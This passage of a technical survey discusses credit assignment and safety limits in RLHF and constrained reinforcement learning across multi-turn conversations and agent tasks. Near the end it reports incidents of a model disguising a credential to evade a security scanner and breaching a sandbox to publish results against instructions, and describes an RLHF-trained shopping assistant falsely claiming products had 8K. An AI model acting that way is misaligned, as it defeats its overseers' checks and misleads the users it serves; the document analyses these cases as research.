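The right-hand side is the policy gradient for a bandit that treats the whole answer as one action. The two sides are equal for each sample, so neither view has an advantage.

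The same holds for harm. With a terminal cost $C$ and a multiplier λ, each token's bracket becomes $(R - b_R) - \lambda (C - b_C)$, which is again the same for all tokens, and the sum is

$$(R - \lambda C - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x), \qquad b = b_R - \lambda b_C$$

The update of λ depends only on the average cost of finished answers, which is the same in the single-step and multi-step views. The constrained problem, including its limit, is therefore the same in both. This is also true with RePO's penalty $\max(C, 0)$, which also depends only on the finished answer.

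Although every token in an answer gets the same blame, this treatment still identifies the tokens responsible for harm on average. In a made-up example, a model begins its reply to a risky prompt with "Sure" or "Sorry" equally often. After "Sure" it gives harmful instructions 80% of the time, at a cost of 1, and after "Sorry" it never does. The average cost of 0.4 serves as the baseline, so the opening word and the rest of the answer each receive a blame of 0.6 if the answer is harmful and −0.4 if it is harmless.

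| Part of the answer | Average blame from the whole answer | True cost advantage |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| "Sorry" | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Harmful continuation of "Sure" | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Harmless continuation of "Sure" | −0.40 | −0.80 |

The openings get exactly the right amount of blame. The two continuations' scores are each 0.40 too high, but this doesn't affect training. The continuations' probabilities add up to one, so training can only move probability between them, and only the gap between their scores matters, which is 1.00 in both columns.

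For the same reason, a baseline can depend on the text so far, as a critic's forecast does, without changing the average gradient. Nguyen and colleagues already used such a baseline. It changes the credit assigned in individual samples and can reduce noise. Treating a whole answer as a single action therefore gives each token the right credit on average, though training may need many answers before the noise averages out.

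### What breaks the agreement in practice

The most serious problem is the learned critic, whose errors bias the credit whenever GAE's parameter $w$ is below 1, as the first section explained. Even when $w$ is 0.95, the effect compounds over tokens, so the outcome at the last token has a weight of only $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006, in the credit for a token 100 places earlier. In a 500-token answer, the credit for the opening words therefore comes almost entirely from the critic.

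Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, tested four values of $w$ on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Reward was highest at $w = 1$ and fell at each lower value (0.95, 0.5 and 0). They concluded that RLHF doesn't need a critic to reduce noise, because a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens. They recommend treating the whole answer as one action and using REINFORCE, which beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate across their models and datasets. However, one of the two datasets is for writing short summaries of Reddit posts, and noise could matter more in answers thousands of tokens long.

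PPO's limit on the size of updates is a smaller departure from treating the whole answer as a single action. It acts on each token's probability separately, but Ahmadian and colleagues found that it took effect less than 5% of the time and that removing it made no meaningful difference.

Although the KL penalty is also applied token by token, it can be treated as part of one reward for the whole answer. The per-token penalties add up to $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, which a program can subtract from the reward once, at the end. On individual samples, this whole-answer version penalises a token for drift that happened before it, while the token-level version counts only the token's own drift and whatever follows. Since no token can influence earlier ones, this difference averages to zero, and both versions have the same optimal policy. At $w < 1$, though, the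 critic must also predict the later penalties, which can add error.

Treating the answer as a single action matters more when rewards are given inside it. If a judge scored every sentence, a program could still add up the scores and treat the total as one reward. The average gradient would stay the same, but the program would lose the information about which sentences were good or bad. *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much such information could help. For a vocabulary of $A$ tokens and answers of length $H$, a learner with only final scores may have to try all $A^H$ answers to find the best. With a score for each token, it needs at most $A^{\xi+1}$ tries, where $\xi$ is small if the scoring model gives the best answer a high probability. In the paper's illustration, with two tokens, answers of length three and $\xi = 1$, the numbers are 8 and 4. For real vocabularies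 the gap would be far larger. But the calculation assumes exact token scores, which people don't supply, and a learner that doesn't generalize between similar answers.

Safe RLHF runs PPO over tokens but is still a bandit method, because its critics can assign credit only among the tokens of one answer. In the five-answer conversation from the first section, the cost of the fifth answer belongs to a different episode from the second answer, so no choice of $w$ can assign any of that cost to the second answer.

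### Credit for single tokens

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) describe a contradiction in RLHF: it rewards the whole answer as a single action, as in a bandit problem, but optimises each token. Ahmadian and colleagues had resolved this mismatch by dropping the token steps, but two other groups that year kept the steps and tried to make use of them.

Rafailov and colleagues started from DPO, whose original derivation treats the whole answer as one action. They showed that the same loss also follows from a token-level MDP. For an ideally trained model $\pi^*$, each token satisfies

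$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

Here $V^*$ is the highest value achievable from a state after subtracting KL penalties. The right-hand side has the same form as the $\delta$ in GAE, which is a reward plus a change in estimated value. DPO thus implicitly assigns credit to each token, and the credit is positive if training has made the token more likely than it was in the reference model.

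Rafailov and colleagues tested this in practice by inserting two errors into a summary of a Reddit post about a job interview. They changed a salary offer from 38,000 to 250,000 and an entry-level position to a management position. Token scores from a 2.8-billion-parameter DPO model singled out both errors and changed little elsewhere. The example is encouraging, but they call their evidence qualitative and ask for a larger study.

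Comparisons of whole answers constrain only each answer's total score, and many ways of dividing that total among tokens fit the comparisons equally well. These divisions all lead to the same best policy, so DPO's division is good enough for training, but it doesn't show which word the raters objected to.

Zhong and colleagues used the token scores as rewards in a method called *Reinforced Token Optimization* (RTO). RTO first trains a model with DPO, then runs PPO with that model's log-ratio as the reward at every token and adds a conventional whole-answer reward at the end. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general feedback about answer quality. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers, RTO's length-corrected win rate was 27.0%, compared with 19.5% for PPO and 17.4% for DPO. RTO matched PPO's performance with an eighth of the data.

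The benchmark scores alone don't show that finer credit assignment caused the gain. PPO used an 8-billion-parameter reward model, while RTO combined the DPO scores with a smaller one, so the methods differed in the reward itself as well as in where they assigned it. The DPO scores also add up to a whole-answer score, and a bandit method could use that total. These benchmarks also don't test whether a model stays within a limit on harm.

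### Is training on reasoning a bandit problem too?

Multi-step credit seems to suit a model better if it writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. *ESPO* (2026) describes the standard set-up for such models, in which each token is an action and the only reward comes at the end, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that this set-up is a bandit problem described in MDP vocabulary. They attribute this to two assumptions, that the state is only the sequence of the model's own tokens and that the training algorithm spreads the final reward evenly over all of them. Under these assumptions, the prompt is the bandit's context and the complete answer is a single arm, which the model builds token by token.

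They then simplify GRPO, which gives every token of an attempt the same advantage. They drop the KL penalty and assume that updates stay small enough to avoid clipping. The advantage then moves outside the sum over tokens, and the simplified objective raises the probability of correct attempts and lowers that of incorrect ones. This closely resembles supervised fine-tuning on the model's own attempts, sorted by a program that checks the answers.

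In their experiments, GRPO and sorted fine-tuning performed about equally on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 92.1% with GRPO and 91.5% with sorted fine-tuning, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 82.4% and 83.7%. Some other results differed more. On the harder MATH-500, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 34.0% with GRPO and 49.4% with fine-tuning, so the methods are less closely equivalent in practice than the algebra suggests.

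Samineni and colleagues are right that generating a single answer can be treated as a bandit problem, but this requires fewer assumptions than they make. As the derivation above shows, it is enough that the reward comes at the end and that no outside events intervene. Giving every token equal credit comes from GRPO, not from the bandit setting, and PPO with a critic works in the same setting. The resemblance to supervised fine-tuning is weak evidence either way, because REINFORCE reweights the model's own actions in any MDP.

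GRPO's division by length, rather than even credit, causes the bias toward longer incorrect answers. Samineni and colleagues found that incorrect answers grew longer during training, and they attribute this to the combination of the two. Under that division, an incorrect attempt with an advantage of −1 receives a penalty of 0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only 0.001 if it has 1,000. In the derivation above, every token receives the full −1, so padding doesn't reduce the penalty per token. Some variants of GRPO already leave out the division.

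The assumption about states fails for agents that use tools, because the next state after a search or a payment contains a result that the agent did not write. The same query may return a useful page one day and an error message the next. The agent therefore can't choose a whole transcript in advance and has to choose how to respond to each result.

When an agent uses tools, the probability of a transcript also includes the probabilities of the tool results, but those don't depend on the model's parameters, so they drop out of the gradient. A program can therefore still estimate the gradient correctly on average by multiplying the final reward, minus a baseline, by the gradient of the log-probability of each token the agent wrote. The environment makes this estimate noisier, because the agent can fail after a sensible search or succeed after a foolish one. If the program instead treats each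 action as a separate bandit episode, the estimate is wrong even on average, because the results of one action affect the situation for the next.

The token credit in DPO is more fragile. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that DPO on full transcripts could teach agents to explore well, but their derivation assumes that the text so far and the new token fully determine the next state. Zhong and colleagues write out the term that this assumption removes, which at each step is the expected value of the next state minus the value of the actual next state. If a search succeeds half the time and success is worth 1, a lucky run is 0.5 better than expected and an unlucky one is 0.5 worse. A rater will tend to prefer the lucky run, and standard DPO can only credit the agent's own tokens for that preference.

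The assumption of one reward at the end fails less completely, because a designer can always add up an agent's costs and report the sum when the task is over. But deleting a file or making a mistaken payment does harm at a known time, and the sum discards that information.

### Four conditions

Treating a whole answer as a single action loses nothing under four conditions. These apply to the setting where people use the model, because training on single answers to a fixed set of prompts always meets the first two.

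1. **Situations arrive independently of the policy.** The derivation takes the prompt $x$ as given. If the model's behaviour changes which prompts it will face, the true gradient has a further term for that influence, and the bandit gradient leaves it out.

2. **The episode ends with the answer.** The return at every token equals $R$, and the cumulative cost equals $C$, only if no later reward or cost depends on what the model wrote.

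3. **The judge sees all that matters.** The scores have to reflect the answer's real effects, which may depend on who reads it and what they do with it. The researchers behind *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* at first asked raters whether an output was potentially harmful. They dropped the question because it took too much speculation about how people would use the output.

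4. **Harm depends on that answer alone.** Total harm must be the sum of the separate answers' costs. If two answers are harmless apart but dangerous together, each can receive a correct cost of zero, and a limit on the average cost will not register the danger.

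## When does the single-step treatment fail?

In a made-up episode with two steps, the model first chooses between A, which earns a reward of 1, and B, which earns 2. Neither has an immediate cost. The second step earns 1 either way, but after B it causes harm half the time, at a cost of 1, and the model can't change those odds at that point. The limit on the expected cost of an episode is 0.2, and there is no discounting.

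Single-step credit compares A and B by their immediate reward and cost. B has the higher immediate reward and neither has an immediate cost, so training settles on B every time. The average reward is 3 and the average cost is 0.5, well over the limit, so the multiplier λ rises. But at the first step λ multiplies a cost of zero, and at the second step every available action has the same expected cost, so none has a cost advantage. Raising λ therefore doesn't change the policy, however large λ gets.

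Multi-step credit charges B with the 0.5 of expected harm that follows it. If the model picks B with probability $p$, the expected reward is $2 + p$ and the expected cost is $0.5p$, so the Lagrangian is

$$L(p, \lambda) = 2 + p - \lambda\,(0.5p - 0.2)$$

The Lagrangian's slope in $p$ is $1 - 0.5\lambda$, so training favours B when $\lambda$ is below 2 and A when $\lambda$ is above 2. The solution is therefore at $\lambda = 2$, where the slope is zero and the limit sets $p$ to 0.4.

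| Credit | Chance of picking B | Reward | Cost | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 100% | 3.0 | 0.5 | keeps rising |
| Multi-step | 40% | 2.4 | 0.2 | 2 |

Single-step credit fails this completely only because the model can't prevent the harm at the second step. Suppose it could also refuse at that step, which prevents the harm but annoys the user and earns −1. With single-step credit, the model would still always choose B, but as λ rose it would learn to refuse afterwards. At λ = 4, refusing is as good as carrying on, and refusing 60% of the time brings the cost down to 0.2, which meets the limit. The reward is only 1.8, though, because the model keeps creating risky situations and then refusing to continue. Multi-step credit still gets 2.4, without any refusals. If later steps can't prevent the harm, single-step credit leads to a broken limit, and if they can, it leads to a model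 that is less helpful than it could be.

A judge with perfect foresight could also solve the problem by counting the 0.5 against B at the first step instead of the second. Single-step credit would then lead to the same 40% mix. Some of the methods below extend credit over more steps, and others are designed to build that foresight into the score.

### Histories written by another model

The example violates one of the four conditions from the last section, that the episode ends with the answer. Conversations also violate the condition that situations arrive independently of the policy, because the model's earlier answers are part of the situation it faces.

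The simplest way to train on a recorded conversation is to treat everything up to the last user message as the prompt and train only the last answer. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) object in *Regressing the Relative Future* that a different model wrote the earlier answers. In use, a model continues conversations it has shaped itself, which may look quite different from the recorded ones. This mismatch between the situations in training and in use is called *covariate shift*. A user can also cause it on purpose. *TRACE* (2026) notes that an attack can shape the context gradually, with no unsafe request in the first turn.

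This mismatch can hide a violation of the safety limit. In the two-step problem, suppose the second-step training data come from an older model that chose B only 20% of the time. The average cost on those data is 0.1, so the limit appears to be met and λ falls to zero. But the new model always chooses B, so its true cost is 0.5. A method needs fresh episodes from the new model to detect this violation and multi-step credit to correct it.

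Gao and colleagues' experiments vary these two ingredients separately. Their method, REFUEL, lets the current model talk to a simulated user and picks one turn at random. It samples two answers at that turn, $y$ and $y'$, and continues both conversations to the end. A reward model scores the two complete conversations, and the difference between the scores estimates how much better one answer is than the other, including its effect on later turns. Training then adjusts the policy to match:

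$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y')}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y')}\right) \approx r(\text{conversation with } y) - r(\text{conversation with } y')$$

Here η sets how far the policy moves. With η = 1, a conversation score that is 0.7 higher roughly doubles the odds of $y$ relative to $y'$. The method doesn't need a critic, but it requires returning to the same point in a conversation, which is easy with a simulated user.

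The researchers trained Llama-3-8B, an open chat model, on conversations of up to five turns in which the larger Llama-3.1-70B played the user. GPT-4 compared each trained model's conversations with the original model's on 500 test prompts. REBEL is the single-turn method that REFUEL extends.

| Earlier turns in training | Credit | Win rate, turn 1 | Win rate, turn 5 | Average, turns 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
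| Recorded | Last turn only (REBEL) | 60.0% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| Recorded | Later turns included | 58.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| Model's own | Last turn only (REBEL) | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| Model's own | Later turns included (REFUEL) | 55.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

Fresh histories and credit for later turns each add two to three points to the average. With 500 prompts, a single win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the averages are only suggestive. The ten-point gap at turn 5 between the top and bottom rows is more convincing. However, part of the gain attributed to credit for later turns may come from training on earlier turns, because the last-turn methods train on one turn per conversation and the others train on any turn.

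In a second test, the user's questions were fixed in advance, so they didn't depend on the model's answers. On a dataset of reasoning tasks, credit for later turns combined with recorded histories had a win rate of only 34.4%, compared with 70.4% for last-turn credit with the same kind of histories and 79.6% for REFUEL with fresh histories. Adding multi-step credit without updating the histories can therefore make a model much worse, though on a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness it lowered the win rate by only one point, from 79.6% to 78.6%. All these figures measure the overall quality of the conversations, and none of the training had a limit on harm.

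### How small risks add up

If every answer has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in a 50-turn conversation is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$$

To keep the risk for the whole conversation at 1%, the risk for each answer could be only about 0.02%. A model can therefore meet a strict limit on single answers and still cause harm in more than a third of long conversations.

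Failures in real conversations are not independent. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested several models in 4,000 three-turn conversations in which the user said they intended to treat themselves medically. The share of unsafe answers was 26.4% at the first turn, 63.0% at the second and 53.1% at the third. If failures were independent, applying the first-turn rate to all three turns would predict that 60% of conversations contain an unsafe answer, while using each turn's own rate would predict 87%. The actual figure was 71.6%. The first prediction is too low because the follow-up questions made unsafe answers more likely, and the second is too high because the failures were concentrated in the same conversations.

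The *hazard rate*, which *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) applies to safety failures, avoids the assumption. It is the chance that a conversation with no earlier failure fails at a given turn. In *TAF-MED*, 26% of conversations failed at the first turn. Of those that began with a safe answer, 54% failed at the second turn, and only 17% of the remainder failed at the third.

Tests of single answers can also rank models wrongly, because a model that is safer at the first turn can be more likely to give unsafe answers later. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave fewer unsafe answers than GPT-5.4 Mini at the first turn (25.8% against 33.8%). But among conversations with a safe first answer, 96.2% later turned unsafe with Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 70.9% with GPT-5.4 Mini.

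The problem appears to be worse in longer conversations. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that the share of safe answers fell from nearly 100% in the opening turns to about 45% at a depth of 11. A sample of conversations continued to a depth of 101, where one model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, gave safe answers only 15% of the time. Over the same stretch, the simulated user's messages generally became safer, so increasingly blatant requests didn't cause the decline. The paper cautions that its results don't show that accumulated context is the only cause.

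These studies tested general chat models. For models trained under an explicit limit on harm, there is one very small test. Pandit and colleagues tried five multi-turn attacks on two such models, Safe RLHF and CS-RLHF, each trained to limit the average harm score of single answers. The attacks succeeded in three of the five conversations with Safe RLHF and two of the five with CS-RLHF. Five conversations are too few to show which method is better, but they do show that a limit on single answers doesn't rule out harm built up over several turns.

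### Judgements made too early

Multi-step credit assignment can attribute a later cost to an earlier action only if someone records that cost. In ordinary RLHF, raters judge an answer before it has had any consequences. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg et al., 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a chatbot that lacks some of the information it needs and can either answer anyway or ask the user for details. A rater who can't see the user's reply, or what the chatbot would do with it, has little basis for choosing between the two.

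One experiment compared multi-turn and single-turn training on simulated lessons. One small language model played a teacher and another played a student, and the teacher wasn't told how the student preferred to learn. Gemini Ultra, a much larger model, stood in for the human raters. Multi-turn training used its choices between complete lessons, along with a critic that estimated the value of each turn. Single-turn training used its choices between two possible answers at the same turn, which it was instructed to make with the rest of the lesson in mind.

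Gemini Ultra also judged the lessons. It preferred those from multi-turn RLHF to those from single-turn RLHF in 82% of comparisons for teachers with 3 billion parameters, but in only 54.8% for teachers with 770 million. It is unclear why the gap was so much wider for the larger model, and two sizes are too few to show a trend.

In a second version of single-turn training, foresight in the score did not make up for the lack of multi-step credit. Shani and colleagues continued the lesson after each of the two answers and had the judge compare the endings. According to a different judging model, this version was no better than the one in which the judge had to guess the effects (it won 48.5% of comparisons), and multi-turn RLHF beat both versions about 60% of the time. Shani and colleagues suggest that the endings went out of date, because they showed what the old policy would do after each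 answer and training then changed the policy.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, get around this by simulating the endings again as training proceeds, at least in their online versions. For each answer $m$ to a conversation history $h$, a simulated user and the model continue the conversation for up to two more turns. The program does this three times, scores the resulting conversations, and uses the average as the reward for $m$:

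$$\text{MR}(m \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{future}}\big[R^*(h,\, m,\, \text{future})\big]$$

The score $R^*$ combines success at the task, a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, and a penalty for length. The training algorithm still receives one reward for each answer. The score plays the same role as the foresighted judge in the two-step problem, but it relies on a simulation instead of perfect knowledge.

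In their most informative experiment, on document editing, they trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B with rewards that differed only in whether they counted zero, one, two or three future turns. The versions whose rewards counted future turns produced better documents, used fewer tokens and were more interactive than the version whose reward didn't. One of the paper's coding examples shows why. A simulated user wanted a function to split a text file into words but gave few details. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred an answer with complete code that relied on several wrong guesses. The forward-looking reward was much higher for an answer that asked about the details, because the code that followed was correct.

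On a separate question-answering test, the model trained with look-ahead asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, but it answered 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, users were 17.6% more satisfied with the trained model and spent 10.4% less time. That study compared it only with the original model, with and without a prompt to ask more questions, so the result doesn't separate the effect of look-ahead from that of training in general.

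None of these experiments measured harm. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) come closer in *RLHS*, which measured whether advice left people worse off. They trained a shopping assistant that could see the features of three products, while the customer could not. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution. A purchase that met the need scored between 0 and 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something unsuitable scored −1.

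With ordinary RLHF, a simulated customer rated the assistant right after the conversation. During training, satisfaction rose while the true value of the purchases fell below zero. In one example, the assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. With *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS), the customer instead found out whether the purchase met the need before giving a rating. The assistant trained this way truthfully said that none of the televisions had 8K.

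Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the two assistants, half of them each. The ratings below run from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Ordinary RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant.

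An early rating depends on what the customer expects to happen, and the assistant's answer influences that expectation. Training can therefore raise the rating by making the customer too optimistic. In RLHS, the outcome comes from a simulation that doesn't depend on what the assistant claimed. The simulation may be inaccurate, but the assistant can't gain by misleading the customer about the outcome.

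RLHS still gives each interaction a single score and doesn't divide credit among its steps. It fixes a failure that multi-step credit assignment could not have fixed by itself, because credit assignment can't pass a harm back to earlier steps if no judge recorded it.

### Harm that only the sequence shows

The remaining condition for the single-step treatment is that harm depends on each answer alone. Suppose one answer gives half of a dangerous procedure and a later answer gives the other half. If a judge scores them separately and gives each a harm score of zero, multi-step credit doesn't help, because it can only pass back the sum of those scores, which is also zero.

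A judge who reads the whole conversation would give the later answer a cost of 1 for completing the procedure. Single-step credit may then be enough, because the model can learn to withhold the second half. It isn't enough if the user can easily find the second half elsewhere, because then the earlier answer caused the harm and training has to penalize that answer.

OpenAI describes a similar problem with users' messages, which may each seem harmless even when they form a worrying pattern over a long conversation. For agents, the best-documented cases come from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), which reports on the internal use of a model that can work on a problem by itself for very long periods.

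In one case, the model found that other systems had submitted private solutions to its problem, and it tried to recover them. A security scanner blocked the first attempt because it detected an access credential, so the model disguised the credential from the scanner. OpenAI concludes that each step can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the outcome. This case only partly supports that conclusion, because the model wrote in its comments to the user and in its reasoning that it was trying to get around the scanner. A reviewer who had read those comments could have objected to that step on its own. The approval system failed as much because it saw too little of each step as because it didn't consider the steps together.

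A second case looks more like the compounding of small risks. Researchers told the model to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the task instructions were to submit them to a public code repository. Earlier models had given up when a sandbox blocked their access to the outside, but this one searched for about an hour, found a weakness in the sandbox and published the results. Posting them broke a direct instruction, so a judge could have penalized that action by itself. This model differed from earlier ones in making more attempts, each of which was another chance to get through.

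OpenAI suspended access to the model and wrote new tests based on the incidents. It also added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. When OpenAI reran a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It also argues that safety tests should run as long as real tasks do, which single-action tests can't.

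### Long conversations in everyday use

A year earlier, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) had acknowledged a related weakness, that ChatGPT's safeguards are sometimes less reliable in long conversations, where parts of the safety training "may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly refer a user to a suicide hotline at the first mention of intent but, many messages later, give an answer that goes against the safeguards. Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that its newest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong.

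Neither the August 2025 statement nor the July 2026 post establishes credit assignment as the cause. OpenAI doesn't say in either how it assigned credit in training, and other explanations are plausible, such as long conversations having been rare in the training data. In the 2026 post, OpenAI points to persistence and forgotten instructions. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember produced a model that stayed within bounds for longer.

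Some of the remedies also work without changing how training assigns credit, because a model that lacks the relevant context can give a bad answer however well credit was assigned. In later work on ChatGPT, OpenAI gave the model short summaries of safety-relevant context. It reports that safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm.

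To isolate the effect of credit assignment, researchers would have to train two copies of a model on the same kind of conversations, with the same harm labels and the same limit on harm, and vary only how far back in a conversation they assign blame. Gao et al. and Shani et al. came fairly close to this comparison for conversation quality, but neither group imposed a limit on harm.

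## How can a safety limit over many steps be written?

In the two-step problem, the limit was on the expected cost of an episode. Harm over many steps can be limited in at least four other ways, and which of two policies counts as safer can depend on which one is used.

The total cost of one episode is $X = \sum_t \gamma^t c_t$, where no cost $c_t$ is negative. In a made-up example, two assistants hold five-answer conversations, with a cost of 1 for each harmful answer and no discounting. The first gives five harmful answers in one conversation out of 100 and none in the others (clustered harm). The second gives one harmful answer in each of five conversations out of 100, and that answer is equally likely to come at any turn (scattered harm).

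| Quantity under the limit | Formula | Clustered harm | Scattered harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | $\mathbb{E}[X] \le d$ | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Expected cost at every step | $\mathbb{E}[c_t] \le d_t$ for all $t$ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Probability of a bad episode | $P(c_t > 0 \text{ for some } t) \le \delta$ | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Average cost of the worst 1% of episodes | $\text{CVaR}_{0.99}(X) \le d$ | 5 | 1 |
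| Total cost in every episode | $P(X \le d) = 1$ | 5 | 1 |

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost in the worst tail of outcomes. Its formula is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \min_\nu \Big( \nu + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(X - \nu,\, 0)\big] \Big)$$

where $\nu$ marks the cost at which the tail begins and $1-\alpha$ is the share of episodes in it.

The two limits on expected cost don't distinguish between the assistants. A limit on the probability of a bad episode is easier to meet when harm is clustered, because a conversation counts as bad only once, however much harm it contains. The last two limits are easier to meet when harm is scattered.

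Some of these limits imply others. Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of a bad episode is never greater than the expected number of harmful steps. An undiscounted limit of 0.05 on that number therefore keeps the probability of a bad episode at or below 5%. The reverse doesn't hold, since a rare bad episode may contain any amount of harm. CVaR, the average over the worst episodes, isn't among their seven formulations. It lies between the average over all episodes and the single worst episode, so a limit on every episode implies the same limit on CVaR, which implies the same limit on the expected total.

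Wachi and colleagues also show how to turn a limit on total cost into a limit at each step, where the cost of a step must not exceed the remaining budget. These step limits depend on what the policy has already done, so a designer can't write them down in advance.

### What discounting does to late harm

A policy can meet a discounted safety limit by postponing harm instead of preventing it. Suppose the limit on expected discounted harm is 0.05, which allows a 5% chance of an immediate harm. At γ = 0.99, the same harm at step 200 counts 0.13 times as much, so the limit allows a 37% chance of it. At γ = 0.95, the harm counts 0.08 times as much at step 50, so the limit allows a 65% chance. With γ = 0.95, the policy could even cause one harm with certainty if it waited until step 59.

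*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) gives a rule for choosing a discounted limit: divide the tolerated rate of dangerous steps by $1-\gamma$. If 10% of steps may be dangerous and γ = 0.99, the limit is 10. The rule assumes that dangerous steps occur evenly over time. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a policy that is safe for the first 230 steps and dangerous at every step after that has a discounted cost of 9.9. It meets the limit even though 77% of its steps are dangerous.

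Discounting harm is exactly right when an episode has a chance of $1-\gamma$ of ending at every step, whatever the agent does. At γ = 0.99, the episode has a 13% chance of lasting until step 200, so a harm due at that step happens only 13% of the time. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that the undiscounted expected cost of such an episode equals the discounted cost of one that never ends.

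Discounting for the chance that an interaction ends requires that chance to be known and constant, as *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) points out. Conversations probably don't meet this condition well, because whether users leave depends partly on the answers they get. If the training conversations end when real ones would, the expected cost already reflects those endings, so discounting counts them twice.

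Other reasons for discounting are practical. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) calls it "a kind of mathematical hack", which keeps the total cost finite when a task never ends. A dialogue with a maximum length has a finite total anyway, and for endless tasks a designer can limit the average cost per step. Discounting also makes training more stable. In *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (2022), agents trained with lower discount factors achieved better undiscounted results on tasks of up to 2,000 steps. That is a good reason to discount during training, but it doesn't justify discounting harm when checking whether the finished policy meets its limit.

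Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang (2022), in *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a discounted limit as a limit on a near-term average, which they say offers no practical safety guarantee. At γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps carry 63% of the weight. They propose changing the penalty that λ multiplies. A penalty of 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, minus a tolerated rate, limits how often violations occur. A penalty equal to the amount by which the cost exceeds a threshold bounds the CVaR. Both penalties apply to single steps, weighted towards early ones, rather than to whole episodes, so they would not distinguish harm concentrated in a few episodes from harm spread across many if the harmful steps came equally early.

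### Why the best policy may toss a coin

The best policy in the two-step problem chose B 40% of the time, because always choosing A leaves the limit of 0.2 unused and always choosing B exceeds it. The best policy also randomises whenever the limit falls between the costs of two fixed policies. According to *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011), when there is only one limit and the same discount factor applies to reward and cost, some best policy randomises between two actions in at most one state. More limits can require more mixing. *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012) proves that, in continuous time, a mixture of $N+1$ policies is enough for $N$ limits.

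Before the coin toss, everyone in the two-step problem faces a 20% risk of harm. Afterwards, 60% of people face no risk and 40% face a 50% risk. The policy meets its limit, but it exposes the second group to this risk even though a safe action was available for them. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives medical treatment as an example of a decision where tossing a coin may be inappropriate.

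Forbidding the policy from using coin flips doesn't necessarily help, because the same share of people can still end up with the risk. Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2018), in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces*, prove that a best policy without randomisation exists if no single state ever has a positive probability, as can happen when states are continuous measurements. Informally, the policy can replace the coin flip with an irrelevant detail, such as the last digit of a sensor reading.

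A policy that never randomises can also meet the limit on average while taking actions whose expected cost, given what the agent has observed, is above the limit. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describe a rover that has to cross a cave. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, which would cost 10 in damage. Tunnel B is free of rocks. The limit on expected cost is 5, and the rover's sensor is right 80% of the time. If the sensor reports rocks in tunnel A, the expected cost of entering is 8, and if it reports none, the expected cost is 2. The two reports are equally likely, so a policy that always enters tunnel A has an expected cost of 5 and meets the limit. But in half of all runs, the rover enters a tunnel that is probably rocky while a safe one is open, which Ho and colleagues call "stochastic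 self-destruction".

Their remedy is to apply the limit again at every point in the episode. For each history $h_t$ that the policy can reach, the cost so far plus the expected cost still to come must stay within the limit:

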